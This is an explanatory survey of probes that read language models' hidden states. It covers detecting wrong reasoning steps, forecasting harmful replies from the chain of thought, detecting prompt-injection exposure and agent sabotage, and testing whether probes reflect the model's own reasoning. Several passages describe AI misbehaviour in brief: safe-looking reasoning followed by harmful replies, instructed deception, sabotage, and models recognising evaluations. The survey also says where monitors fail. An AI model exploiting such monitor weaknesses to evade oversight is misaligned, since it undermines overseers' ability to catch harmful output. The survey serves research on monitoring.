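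The probe's main test was to find wrong steps written by Qwen3-8B. Ni and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, recall is the share of wrong steps that the probe flags, and the curve shows how the two change as the threshold for flagging a step moves. A perfect probe scores 1.0. Random guessing scores about the share of steps that are wrong, so scores from different datasets aren't directly comparable. The last three columns below separate maths, which matches the training data, from planning and general knowledge, which don't.

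| Method | Maths | Planning and general knowledge | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.129 | 0.368 | 0.278 |
| Best process reward model | 0.514 | 0.595 | 0.565 |
| ReProbe, hidden states, self-marked | 0.498 | 0.667 | 0.604 |
| ReProbe, hidden states, marked by DeepSeek-R1 | 0.488 | 0.639 | 0.582 |
| ReProbe, attention and scores, self-marked | 0.461 | 0.618 | 0.559 |

The comparison included six process reward models 750 to 810 times larger than ReProbe. The best of them scored slightly higher than ReProbe on maths, but ReProbe scored clearly higher on other kinds of question. All of these methods were trained on maths, so the second column shows how well each generalises.

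A probe trained on DeepSeek-R1's marks might have learned its marking habits, which would raise the probe's score because DeepSeek-R1 also marked the test steps. That can't explain ReProbe's results, because the version trained on the model's own marks did better. DeepSeek-R1's marks matched human marks on 95% of steps in one large maths set and on 87% to 99% in the others.

A system can use step scores to choose between whole solutions or to guide the model as it writes one. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N complete solutions, and a common rule is to score each by its lowest-scoring step. Under this rule, a solution with step scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6 beats one with 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4, because its lowest score is 0.5 rather than 0.3. In beam search, the system compares partial solutions after every step. Ni and colleagues kept five partial solutions, sampled five continuations of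 each, and continued with the best five of those 25.

Best-of-N selection modestly raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy over eight datasets, from 59.8% with one attempt to 61.5% with the best process reward model and 61.9–62.8% with ReProbe, depending on the version. A perfect selector would have reached 72.1%. In beam search on seven datasets, the best ReProbe version reached 76.6% and the best process reward model 71.6%. But the weakest ReProbe version reached only 70.0%, so the choice of inputs and labels matters as much as the choice between a probe and a reward model.

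ReProbe took 13 to 14 seconds to score 500 MATH solutions, while the large process reward models took from 34 seconds to almost six minutes. This makes ReProbe 2.6 to 25 times as fast, not counting the time the language model needs to write the solutions. Much of the range comes from software rather than model size. One process reward model with 1.5 billion parameters took 17 seconds, and another of the same size took more than eight minutes.

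The results were weaker for other models. With Qwen3-32B in its native reasoning mode, ReProbe scored 0.585 overall at finding wrong steps, while the best process reward model scored 0.613. With Qwen3-1.7B, best-of-N with ReProbe was right 60.6% of the time, the same as choosing the solution to which the model gave the highest probability. That method needs no probe. Qwen3-1.7B is the closest of these models to what a phone can run, so its result is the more discouraging one for low-power use. Both probes were trained on only a third as many solutions as the one for Qwen3-8B.

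### LiLaVe and other small verifiers

*Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler design, LiLaVe, which judges a complete answer rather than each step. It takes hidden states from five layers at each of the last 16 tokens, 80 in all. Gradient-boosted decision trees score each hidden state, and LiLaVe averages the scores. The trees are small flowcharts of yes-or-no comparisons, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Training requires labels only for whether the final answer was right, so the individual steps don't have to be marked.

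With Llama 3.1 8B, LiLaVe had an AUROC of 0.86 on GSM8K and 0.88 on MATH. Two outcome reward models with 8 billion parameters scored 0.81 and 0.88 on GSM8K, and 0.79 and 0.90 on MATH. LiLaVe was trained on about 5,000 solutions per dataset, and the reward models on more than 250,000. Zhang and colleagues got much weaker probe results from an ordinary Llama model than from one trained on long reasoning, and suggested that this training strengthens the signal. LiLaVe's score on MATH casts some doubt on that conclusion, because it suggests that a better probe may recover much of the signal from the ordinary model.

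Once the hidden states were available, LiLaVe scored 1,319 answers in about 3.4 seconds on a laptop's processor, while an 8-billion-parameter verifier took nearly 20 minutes on a data-centre GPU. This 350-fold difference applies only to checking the answers. Piotrowski and colleagues point out that if the generator and verifier are similar in size, removing the verifier can at most halve the total time.

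They also used LiLaVe to decide when a second attempt was worthwhile. Telling Llama after every answer that it was wrong and asking for a new one lowered accuracy by 15 to 30 percentage points, because the model changed many correct answers. Doing so only when LiLaVe's score was low raised accuracy on all four datasets, substantially on two. The best threshold differed between datasets, so someone has to tune it for each one.

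*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) describes a different kind of small verifier, a transformer with about 2 million parameters. It reads the hidden state at the end of each reasoning step and scores the whole solution. It matched or beat a text verifier with 55 million parameters in 15 of 16 combinations of model and maths dataset. A process reward model with 7 billion parameters was still better on the harder datasets, especially AIME.

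### Where correctness probes fail

A probe can become unreliable on questions that differ from its training data. Zhang and colleagues found that a probe trained on GSM8K kept an AUROC of 0.80 on MATH but fell to 0.56 on logic puzzles, close to guessing. Transfer was uneven even within maths. For QwQ-32B, a probe trained on MATH scored 0.55 on the easier GSM8K. Piotrowski and colleagues saw a similar pattern with LiLaVe, which scored 0.53 on simple linear equations when trained on MATH and 0.87 when trained on GSM8K.

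Calibration can fail while the ranking still looks acceptable. When Zhang and colleagues moved the Llama probe from MATH to AIME, the AUROC was still 0.76, but the calibration error rose to 0.28. If a rule then stopped at 85% confidence, its answers would be correct at a rate quite different from 85%. Dong and colleagues set their stopping rules to lose at most 5% of questions, but when they moved the rules to new tasks, the loss exceeded that limit in 18 of 44 cases. Recalibrating fixed every case, but it requires labelled questions from the new task.

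ReProbe's good results on planning and general knowledge show that probes can transfer well. Variety in the training data seems to help. Ni and colleagues trained one version on 2,000 similar maths questions and another on 2,000 varied ones. The first had an overall score of 0.461 and the second 0.507.

A probe with a high AUROC can still be poor at choosing between solutions to the same problem. Yuan and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.95 for a probe on Qwen2.5-3B, but using it to pick from 12 solutions to each problem gave the right answer 62% of the time, compared with 75% for taking the most common answer. The probe was trained on one solution to each of 100 problems, so it could score well partly by recognising hard problems, which doesn't help with choosing between solutions to the same one. Li and Zhu removed this shortcut by training HSRM only on comparisons between right and wrong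 solutions to the same problem. LiLaVe's top choice also fell behind a simple vote as the number of solutions grew, probably because a larger pool contains more wrong answers that the verifier scores highly. Using LiLaVe's scores to weight the votes worked best.

Finding the step that ruined a solution is harder still. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied wrong solutions to hard maths problems by Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They had the model continue several times from different points along each solution and counted how often it reached the correct answer. Some solutions never had a realistic chance of succeeding, some could still have succeeded right up to the end, and others lost their chance at a particular step.

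They then trained a probe to predict whether the final answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.81, only slightly better than the 0.77 to 0.78 of a classifier using simple features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked. A wrong solution counted as missed if the probe gave it at least a 0.5 probability of being right. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe missed 81% of the solutions that a single step had ruined, which are the errors that most need a warning, and 47% of those that another attempt from near the end could have saved.

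Subhnil and colleagues tested other probes for locating the fatal step, which typically came 70% to 75% of the way through. They compared these probes with a rule that uses only the solution's length and always picks the same relative position. For the smaller model, a probe trained specifically on this task failed to beat the rule in all ten runs, although averaging five such probes beat it under one of two training set-ups. For the larger model, they tested only one design, and it did worse than the rule every time. The labels were noisy because they came from as few as four continuations per point, and better labels might reveal a signal that these probes missed.

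## Probe designs: which layers, which tokens, how large

A probe can miss a signal because it reads the wrong layer or tokens, or because it is too simple to decode what it reads. Each extra layer, token or probe weight also adds computation and data movement.

### Which layer to read

Several of the correctness probes described above read the model's last layer, but an earlier layer is often better. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 144,000 tests of linear probes. About 54,000 of these were on nine language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using 24 text classification tasks that covered 31 languages. Probes worked best about 70% of the way through the Qwen3 models and close to halfway through Llama 3 and Gemma 3.

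Accuracy also depended on where within a layer the probe read, and choosing this position together with the depth gave larger gains than choosing either alone. Each layer rescales the residual stream before its MLP processes it. A probe that read this rescaled stream at 60% depth was on average 2.4 percentage points more accurate than one that read the residual stream after the last layer. Reading the ordinary residual stream at 60% depth gained only about 0.5 points, and made the smallest Llama model's probe worse. Rescaling may help because it brings the tokens' vectors to similar lengths, so that no single token dominates the average that the probe reads.

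Probing the rescaled stream at 60% depth in every model achieved 86% of the improvement that probing the best place in each model would have given. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because Odonnat and colleagues chose 60% depth after seeing results from the same models. The best depth for judging a reasoning step could also differ from the best depth for classifying a text.

In image models, by contrast, the best place to probe was most often inside the last layer's MLP, but it moved to earlier layers when the researchers added blur or noise to the test images.

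For some properties, the choice of layer hardly matters. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tested probes that detect whether an AI agent has read text containing hidden instructions from an attacker. Linear probes at layers 4, 12, 18 and 24 had AUROCs between 0.948 and 0.972. Giving the probe three neighbouring layers at once lowered the average AUROC from 0.964 to 0.956.

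### Combining readings from many tokens

A reasoning step has many tokens, and a probe can produce a score for each of them. Let s_t = w·h_t + b be the score at token t, and T the number of tokens. The common pooling rules turn these into a single score S:

- last token: S = s_T
- mean: S = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_T) / T
- maximum: S = max(s_1, s_2, …, s_T)
- attention: S = Σ a_t (v·h_t), where a_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ_j exp(q·h_j)

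The sigmoid then converts S into a probability. An attention probe learns two lists of weights, q and v, where q determines how much each token counts and v determines what the probe reads from it. The token weights a_t are positive and add up to 1. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also uses a maximum of rolling means, which averages the scores within a moving window and takes the highest average.

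Suppose a text has 20 tokens. One, somewhere in the middle, scores 4, and the other 19 score −3. For the attention probe, let q·h be 5 at the token that scores 4 and 0 at the others.

| Pooling rule | S | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | −3 | 0.05 |
| Mean | −2.65 | 0.07 |
| Maximum | 4 | 0.98 |
| Attention | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| Maximum of rolling means over 4 tokens | −1.25 | 0.22 |

Taking the mean nearly erases a single strong reading, especially in a long text. Taking the maximum preserves that reading at any length, along with any errors. If every harmless token had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a falsely high score, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens would have a 63% chance of containing at least one. The rolling mean is a compromise that suppresses a single spike, but three scores of 4 in a row would give a probability of 0.90.

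All these rules can run while the model is writing. Even attention needs only two running sums, one for the numerator and one for the denominator, and each new token adds one term to each. Kramár and colleagues point out that the probe therefore doesn't have to recompute its weights over the whole text at every token.

*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on three models, using 17 concepts such as toxicity and academic tone and passages of mostly 300 to 500 tokens. The best rule, which combines windows of tokens, had an average AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token. The gap is small partly because six concepts were easy under every competitive rule. On six concepts of medium difficulty, the best rule led by 0.04 to 0.11. Changing how a concept's direction was constructed could change the AUROC by 0.15, so pooling isn't always the most important choice.

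Harder tasks seem to benefit more from using more than the last token. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) reports that the last token worked best for recognising environmental topics, the easiest of its three tasks. For social and governance topics, taking the maximum of each hidden-state entry across tokens before the probe scored them worked best.

Attention pooling did very well in Goodfire's study of early answers, but it has to learn which tokens to weight as well as what to detect. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested probes that can be moved between models. For these probes, attention pooling did much worse than mean pooling when the training data was unbalanced, and it was still worse on long replies when the data was balanced. For ordinary single-model probes, the two methods did about equally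 well.

### Forecasting a reply from the chain of thought

The choice of pooling rule mattered much more in Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues' *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026). The aim was to use only a model's hidden states during the prompt and chain of thought to predict whether its final reply would be harmful. Reading the text isn't enough, because in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, the reasoning looked safe but the reply was harmful. The tests covered seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Another model, WildGuard, judged which replies were harmful, so some labels are probably wrong.

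The main probe reads 12 or 14 layers, taking every second layer and skipping the early ones, since neighbouring layers hold similar information. It works as follows:

1. At each of these layers, a three-layer network turns every token's hidden state into a vector of 256 entries.
2. For each entry, the probe keeps the highest value that any token has produced so far.
3. A linear layer turns the resulting vector into a score for that layer of the model.
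4. A weighted sum of these scores, followed by the sigmoid, gives the probability of a harmful reply.

The probe learns the weights in the last step, so nobody has to search for the best layer. It has 46 to 86 million parameters, several times as many as ReProbe.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared the large probe with the maximum against two probes that used a simpler statistical classifier at each layer, one reading only the last token and the other the mean hidden state. Across 28 combinations of model and training data, the average AUROC was 0.720 for the last-token probe, 0.913 for the mean probe and 0.925 for the large probe. The last-token probe was the worst in every combination. The mean probe had the highest single result, 0.974.

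The last-token and mean probes differ only in pooling, so pooling explains the 0.19 gap between them. The large network scored only about 0.01 higher than the simpler classifier did with the mean. Three language models that predicted the outcome from the chain of thought scored between 0.66 and 0.88.

Results for single layers of a 32-layer model suggest why the exact choice of layers matters little here. With pooling, the AUROC was 0.64 at the first layer and 0.94 at the ninth. It then stayed between 0.93 and 0.96 until the 27th, and fell to 0.91 at the last.

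The researchers also looked for training data that takes less compute to produce. The most faithful method is to have each model write its reasoning and reply to thousands of prompts and then label the replies. Their alternative puts conversations from an existing labelled dataset into a fixed template that ends with an unfinished sentence about whether the content is harmful. The model only has to read these. For the Llama and Qwen models, the large probe's average AUROC was 0.954 with templates and 0.965 with the models' own output. For the two Gemma models, the gap was at least 0.10. The labelled conversations without a template worked about as well as the template for Llama and Qwen and better for Gemma, so the existing labels may matter more than the template.

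Updating the probe's prediction at every token gives a trajectory, a curve of the predicted probability over the course of the reasoning. Predictions from the last token alone jump by 0.26 on average between tokens, so any single reading is unreliable. Averaging over all tokens so far gives a smoother curve, but each new token changes it less as the text grows. If the probe instead keeps the maximum of each value so far, these maximums can only rise, but the probability can still fall because the next layer gives some of them negative weights.

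Chrabąszcz and colleagues summarised each trajectory by features such as its average, its slope, its jump at the start of the reasoning, and the time it spent above 0.7. They trained a random forest (many decision trees that vote) to predict the outcome from these features. Across 112 combinations of model, training data and test data, the forest beat the probe's final reading in 89 and was significantly worse in 14. In the 34 cases where the final reading had an AUROC below 0.70, the average gain was 0.217.

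Part of that gain comes from correcting probes that had failed badly. On the Aegis dataset, the probe for Gemma-4-12B scored 0.31, which is worse than guessing. Reversing its scores would have given 0.69. The trajectory classifier reached 0.80 without any training on Aegis, and retraining only the forest on Aegis raised its score to 0.93, so adapting to new data may not require a new probe.

The results are less encouraging for the cases where a probe is most needed, when the reasoning looks safe but the reply is harmful. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of safe replies, the final reading caught 38% of these 508 cases and the trajectory classifier caught 42%, a difference that could be due to chance.

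Wrong answers in maths were also harder to predict, with the probe's AUROC ranging from 0.66 to 0.76 on MATH and from 0.31 to 0.76 on GSM8K. Trajectory features helped with new categories of problem within MATH, adding 0.063 on average, but for five of the seven models they did not help when the classifier was transferred between MATH and GSM8K. Classifiers for maths errors were close to their best after only 5% of the reasoning, while those for harmful replies kept improving as more of the reasoning was included.

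### Whether larger probes read more

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) tested probe size more directly in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* by training ten probe designs on the same labels. Their probes predict whether a reasoning step is important, meaning that the model can't reach the right answer without it.

To create the labels, they took correct solutions to maths problems from five reasoning models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. They first set aside the steps that had little measured influence on the answer, then tried deleting the remaining steps one at a time. They made a deletion permanent if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the shortened reasoning was still something the model might plausibly write. They labelled the steps set aside at the start as removable and those that survived to the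 end as important. Steps deleted in between got no label, so the probes had to separate only the clearer cases.

Every probe took as input the mean hidden state over the tokens of a step. Some probes also averaged over the model's layers, which gives a single short vector, and others kept the layers separate. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five models on two sets of problems, where random guessing would be right half the time.

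| Probe | Layers | HARP | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Averaged | 75.8% | 77.8% |
| Network with 128 hidden units | Averaged | 80.0% | 81.7% |
| Linear | Separate | 78.4% | 81.4% |
| Network with 16 hidden units | Separate | 80.6% | 81.6% |
| Network with 128 hidden units | Separate | 81.4% | 82.2% |
| Network with 4,096 hidden units | Separate | 81.3% | 81.3% |

Keeping the layers separate improved the linear probe by about three points, and adding a small hidden layer improved it by up to two more. Increasing that hidden layer from 16 to 4,096 units, which multiplies the number of weights by about 256, changed the average accuracy by less than one point. Small transformers that read every token at every layer took much more compute to train and did worse than the simpler probes.

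The probe that read all layers beat every single-layer probe, so for this property the extra layers carry information. When the model processed a step without the reasoning before it, accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged the steps from the text alone, was right at most 60% of the time, even when it was given the full reasoning.

Since the labels depended partly on measurements of the model's internals, the probes might have learned to reproduce those measurements. To check, Nikankin and colleagues made new labels by deleting steps in random order, and the probes were still 75% to 83% accurate. Probes worked about as well on the hidden states of a different reasoning model that had read the same text, so the signal isn't specific to the model that wrote the text.

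Larger probes also made little difference in most other comparisons. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a network with one hidden layer improved the AUROC on medical questions by only 0.037. A simpler probe, which takes the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes, beat the ordinary linear probe by 0.070 on the writing style furthest from the training data. In the prompt-injection study, linear probes averaged 0.964 and a larger network with shortcut connections averaged 0.897.

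Small networks sometimes outperform linear probes. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used hidden states from before the reply to predict whether a model would succeed. A small network generally did no better than a linear probe, but when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length, the network's AUROC was 0.76 and the linear probe's was 0.64. This advantage depended on the task, and the network did worse at predicting the model's numerical success rate.

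*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) had far more training data, about 153,000 examples, and tested four designs for detecting sabotage by AI agents: linear probes, small networks, a medium-sized probe based on how hidden states vary together across tokens, and a small transformer. On most of the larger models, all four scored within 0.05 AUROC of each other. But on Kimi K3, the linear probes scored 0.89, the small networks 0.94, and the other two 0.98. Those two read many tokens and combine several layers, while the linear probes and small networks read one token and average their scores over layers. The medium-sized probe did as well as the transformer, so reading more tokens and combining layers may explain more of the gain than probe size does.

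### Choosing a design

These results suggest a few rules for building a probe:

- Start at about 60% depth, then compare a few other layers on held-out data. The best layer can lie well outside the usual range: *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* used layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, at about 39% depth.
- Pool over the whole passage when the signal could be anywhere in it, as in the harmfulness forecasts. A single token is a reasonable choice when its position is fixed, such as the last token before the reasoning starts, where linear probes could already predict many answers.
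- Use the same pooling rule in training and in operation. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took directions fitted at the last token and scored every token with them. Taking the maximum of those scores lowered the AUROC in every case reported.
- Begin with a linear probe, and add a small hidden layer only if there are thousands of examples. In *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026), a small network gave no overall benefit with 565 examples. With 15,384 examples from another dataset, it was better in all 12 comparisons, but by no more than 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1.
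- If a linear probe on one layer falls short, try adding layers spread through the model before adding hidden units. This helped in the step-importance study, whereas three neighbouring layers didn't help to detect prompt injection.
- Test the probe in the number format it will use in operation. Chrabąszcz and colleagues initially ran their mean-pooling probe in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, and it scored close to chance. The classifier was comparing two numbers in the thousands that differed by about 1, and the format rounded the difference away. The same probe worked well in 32 bits.

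## Testing whether a probe reports the model's own reasoning

A probe can predict a label accurately without reporting the model's own reasoning. It may compute the label itself, read information that the model doesn't use, or rely on a feature that correlates with the label only in the test data. Showing that a probe reads the model's reasoning therefore requires separate tests of whether the information is present in the hidden state, whether the model uses it, and whether the probe still reads it on new data.

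### Whether the information is present

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. The probes read the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018, and labelled each word of a text with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, Hewitt and Liang built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label. If "cat" is assigned label 17, every "cat" in the training and test texts has label 17. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and remembering its label.

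Most test words also occur in the training text, so memorising pays off, unlike in the random-label check on Goodfire's attention probe.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. The table gives results for four probes, in percent. The first linear probe can read only ten directions in the hidden state.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
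|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ten directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The largest network was 0.1 points more accurate than the ordinary linear probe, but it learned random labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo encodes. ELMo may still encode the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats such low selectivity as inconclusive.

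Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe's part-of-speech predictions rely partly on this information.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to control tasks. They question why a good probe should be bad at memorising, since memorising words is part of knowing a language. They argue that the most accurate probe, whatever its size, gives the best estimate of how much information a hidden state holds. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the hidden state encoding the answer.

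Pimentel and colleagues' argument implies that if every sentence produces different hidden states, those states contain exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. A sufficiently powerful probe could recover the text and work out the grammar from it. By the same reasoning, it could solve a maths problem that the model had merely read. It is therefore more useful to ask how easily a probe can extract the information, though the researchers concede that ease of extraction is hard to define.

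*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that control accuracy depends not only on the probe, which it is meant to measure, but also on how easily the hidden states reveal each word. The paper's own method, which probes a model through prompts, scored 74% on a control task and so looked unselective, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. This practical problem is the main difficulty for monitoring reasoning, because a reasoning step rarely recurs word for word and a probe therefore has no fixed label to memorise.

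### Accuracy against complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, judge probes on both simplicity and accuracy instead of favoring one. They train many probes of different sizes on the same hidden states and plot each one's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is on the Pareto frontier if every probe that beats it on one measure does worse on the other.

The four probes above illustrate this, with control accuracy as a rough measure of complexity. The network with 10 hidden units is off the frontier because the ordinary linear probe matches its accuracy and memorises less. The other three are on the frontier, and moving from the simplest to the largest of them raises accuracy by 0.3 points and control accuracy by 28.8. The frontier thus shows how much each increase in probe size adds to accuracy, and how much it adds to the probe's capacity to learn the task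 without the model's help.

Pimentel and colleagues compared whole frontiers by the area under them over a fixed range of complexity. A larger area means that simpler probes can read the property more accurately. For linear probes, they measured complexity by the size of the weight matrix or by the number of independent directions it reads. For neural network probes, they shuffled the training labels and measured how many of the shuffled labels a probe could memorise. Unlike in a control task, the same word can have different labels in different places, and the probe is scored on its training data.

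Small probes labeled parts of speech about as accurately as large ones, so the frontier was nearly flat. The task was also too easy to be informative, since looking words up in a table of training labels was already right 86% of the time in English. Dependency parsing, which means identifying the word that each word in a sentence depends on, showed clearer differences between representations. In English, the area under the frontier was 0.57 for hidden states from BERT, an early transformer, 0.40 for fixed word vectors that ignore context, and 0.39 for random vectors.

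The same kind of plot can be drawn with the number of weights on the horizontal axis, which is closer to measuring the resources a probe uses on a phone or microcontroller. For the step-importance probes, this curve was nearly flat. But a probe's weight count is not the same as its capacity to memorise, so ranking probes by each may give different orders. Pimentel and colleagues call measuring complexity an open problem. They also show that simplicity alone is a poor guide, because with the simplest probes, an encoding that only identifies each word beats BERT.

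A good position on the frontier means that a small probe can extract the information. This is also only part of fidelity, because the model may not use that information.

### Whether the model uses the information

A model's hidden states can contain information that serves no purpose in its task. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. A probe could still learn to predict that property from the hidden states.

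To find out whether a model uses something, researchers change the hidden state during a run and watch the output. The simplest change removes the probe's direction w from the hidden state h:

h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

The toy probe has w = (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) and b = −1.2, and the hidden state is h = (0.5, −1.0, 2.0). Here w·h is 1.6 and w·w is 1.89, so the formula subtracts about 0.85 times w from h, leaving h′ ≈ (−0.35, −1.42, 1.32). The probe's weighted sum is now zero and its probability is 0.23, as they would be for any hidden state after this subtraction. The model then runs its remaining layers on h′. If its answer changes, the removed direction probably affected the original answer.

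After researchers remove a probe's direction, another direction may still carry the same information, so they need to train a new probe on the altered states, remove its direction too, and repeat. Removing any direction can also impair the model somewhat, so they need to compare the effect with that of removing random directions.

Such tests have given mixed results. Belinkov reports that one team removed parts of speech and other grammatical properties this way and found that the model did not always need the properties that probes read well. Another team adjusted hidden states to make a probe's reading more accurate, and the language model became better at matching verbs to their subjects.

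In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively when asked whether statements were true, and studied a probe for truth at layer 20. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a hidden state as a few active features out of many thousands. They ranked the features by how closely each matched the probe's weights and, separately, by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

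Removing features that ranked high for both the probe and the model's answer changed that answer for 13% of statements with 16 features removed and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed the answer for 6% of statements, and removing random features changed it for 1%. The probe-only features mainly affected the probe's output. When the researchers repeated the test on five resamples of the data, the contrast shrank to 10.5% against 5.9%. Some of the contrast is also expected, because they chose the shared features for their influence on the answer. The more useful finding is that the probe's weights alone did not identify the shared features.

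*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the opposite mismatch in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the objects' hidden states influenced the count, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the last layers, a probe could easily read the count from these states, but changing them had no effect. The last-layer result resembles the arithmetic model in which the bridge state stayed readable long after the answer had stopped depending on it.

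A removal test can also fail because of the probe's weights. A linear classifier's weights are set partly to cancel noise, so they may not point along the difference between the two classes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* avoids this problem by using a causal effect as the label. Its linear probes predict which of the hidden states copied from a chain of thought will produce the right answer. Their average AUROC over 25 tasks was 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

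The researchers then built a direction for each question by subtracting half the average of its failed states from the average of its successful ones. Turning the model's last prompt state to this direction raised Llama's accuracy from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for a full chain of thought. Turning it towards the average failed state lowered accuracy to 9%. The model can clearly use what distinguishes these states. But the method needs the correct answer to sort the states, so it cannot be used to answer new questions. A single average direction for a whole task gave no improvement.

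### The faithfulness-decay study

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared what probes can read during written reasoning with how much the answer depends on that reasoning. They tested DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three tasks, using 100 examples of each. Linear probes read every layer at the end of each step, with a different target for each task:

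- In Dyck-n, the model names the next closing bracket in a nested sequence. The probe predicts the stack depth, which is the number of brackets still open.
- PrOntoQA consists of logic problems about invented categories, with rules such as "Every wumpus is a zumpus." The probe predicts the truth value of the final conclusion.
- For the school maths problems of GSM8K, the probe predicts whether a step adds, subtracts or multiplies.

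The causal test left the hidden states alone and changed the text. The researchers corrupted one step, for example by turning "15 × 2 = 30" into "15 × 2 = 32", cut off everything after it, and measured how confident the model still was in the right answer. Let m be the gap between the model's score for the right answer and its highest score for a wrong one:

effect = 100 · (m_clean − m_corrupted) / |m_clean|

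If the gap falls from 4 to 1, the effect is 75. A negative effect means the corruption made the model more confident in the right answer.

| Model | Task | Task accuracy | Probe accuracy | Effect of corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Dyck-n | 47.2% | 81.1% | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek | PrOntoQA | 100% | 91.7% | 84.3 |
| DeepSeek | GSM8K | 100% | 81.8% | 96.1 |
| Llama | Dyck-n | 64.4% | 74.9% | 0.6 |
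| Llama | PrOntoQA | 100% | 91.8% | 20.6 |
| Llama | GSM8K | 100% | 71.2% | 96.7 |
| Gemma | Dyck-n | 0.0% | 82.0% | 12.4 |
| Gemma | PrOntoQA | 99.0% | 91.7% | −52.5 |
| Gemma | GSM8K | 100% | 74.2% | 61.5 |

On PrOntoQA, the three probes were almost equally accurate, but the effect ranged from 84 to −52. Someone who saw only the probe scores would have concluded that the three models were doing the same thing. The mismatch was different for Gemma on Dyck-n, where a probe could usually read how many brackets were open, but the model never gave the right bracket after writing out its reasoning.

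The effect also depended on the position of the corrupted step. Ye and colleagues call the step with the largest effect the reasoning horizon, and report that later steps contribute little or even interfere. They place the horizon 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning, but their results for individual models and tasks range from 63% to 100%, with the horizon at the last step for Llama and DeepSeek on PrOntoQA.

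These results don't settle whether the models use the probed information. The study tested reliance on the written steps, and a model that ignores its own text could still use a truth value it has computed internally. Testing that would require removing the probe's direction. A small effect from cutting off the later steps is also ambiguous, because the earlier steps may already have been enough to determine the answer.

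A correctness probe that reliably flags wrong answers is useful even if the model doesn't use the signal the probe detects. A causal test is necessary when the probe is used to explain how the model reached its answer, or to change the answer by editing the hidden state.

### Whether the probe keeps reading the same thing

The data a probe processes in operation may differ from its test data in subject, length or format. SingProbe's accuracy fell on freely generated text, for example, and Google's Gemini probes failed on long prompts. The Llama probes that predicted successful copies had an average AUROC of 0.84 on their own task, 0.71 on other tasks of the same reasoning type and 0.65 on tasks of other types.

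Shortcuts in the labels are harder to notice. If the positive examples share some feature that the negative ones lack, the probe may learn that feature instead of the intended property. Ordinary held-out data has the same flaw, so the probe still scores very well on it.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines probes that researchers have trained to distinguish evaluation prompts from ordinary ones, to find out whether models recognise that they are being tested. Evaluation prompts tend to have a rigid format, such as multiple choice. When the study rewrote ordinary prompts in that format, a standard probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluations. Training on both kinds of prompt in both formats cut that error rate to 7.2%, and the new probe still recognised evaluation prompts in casual wording.

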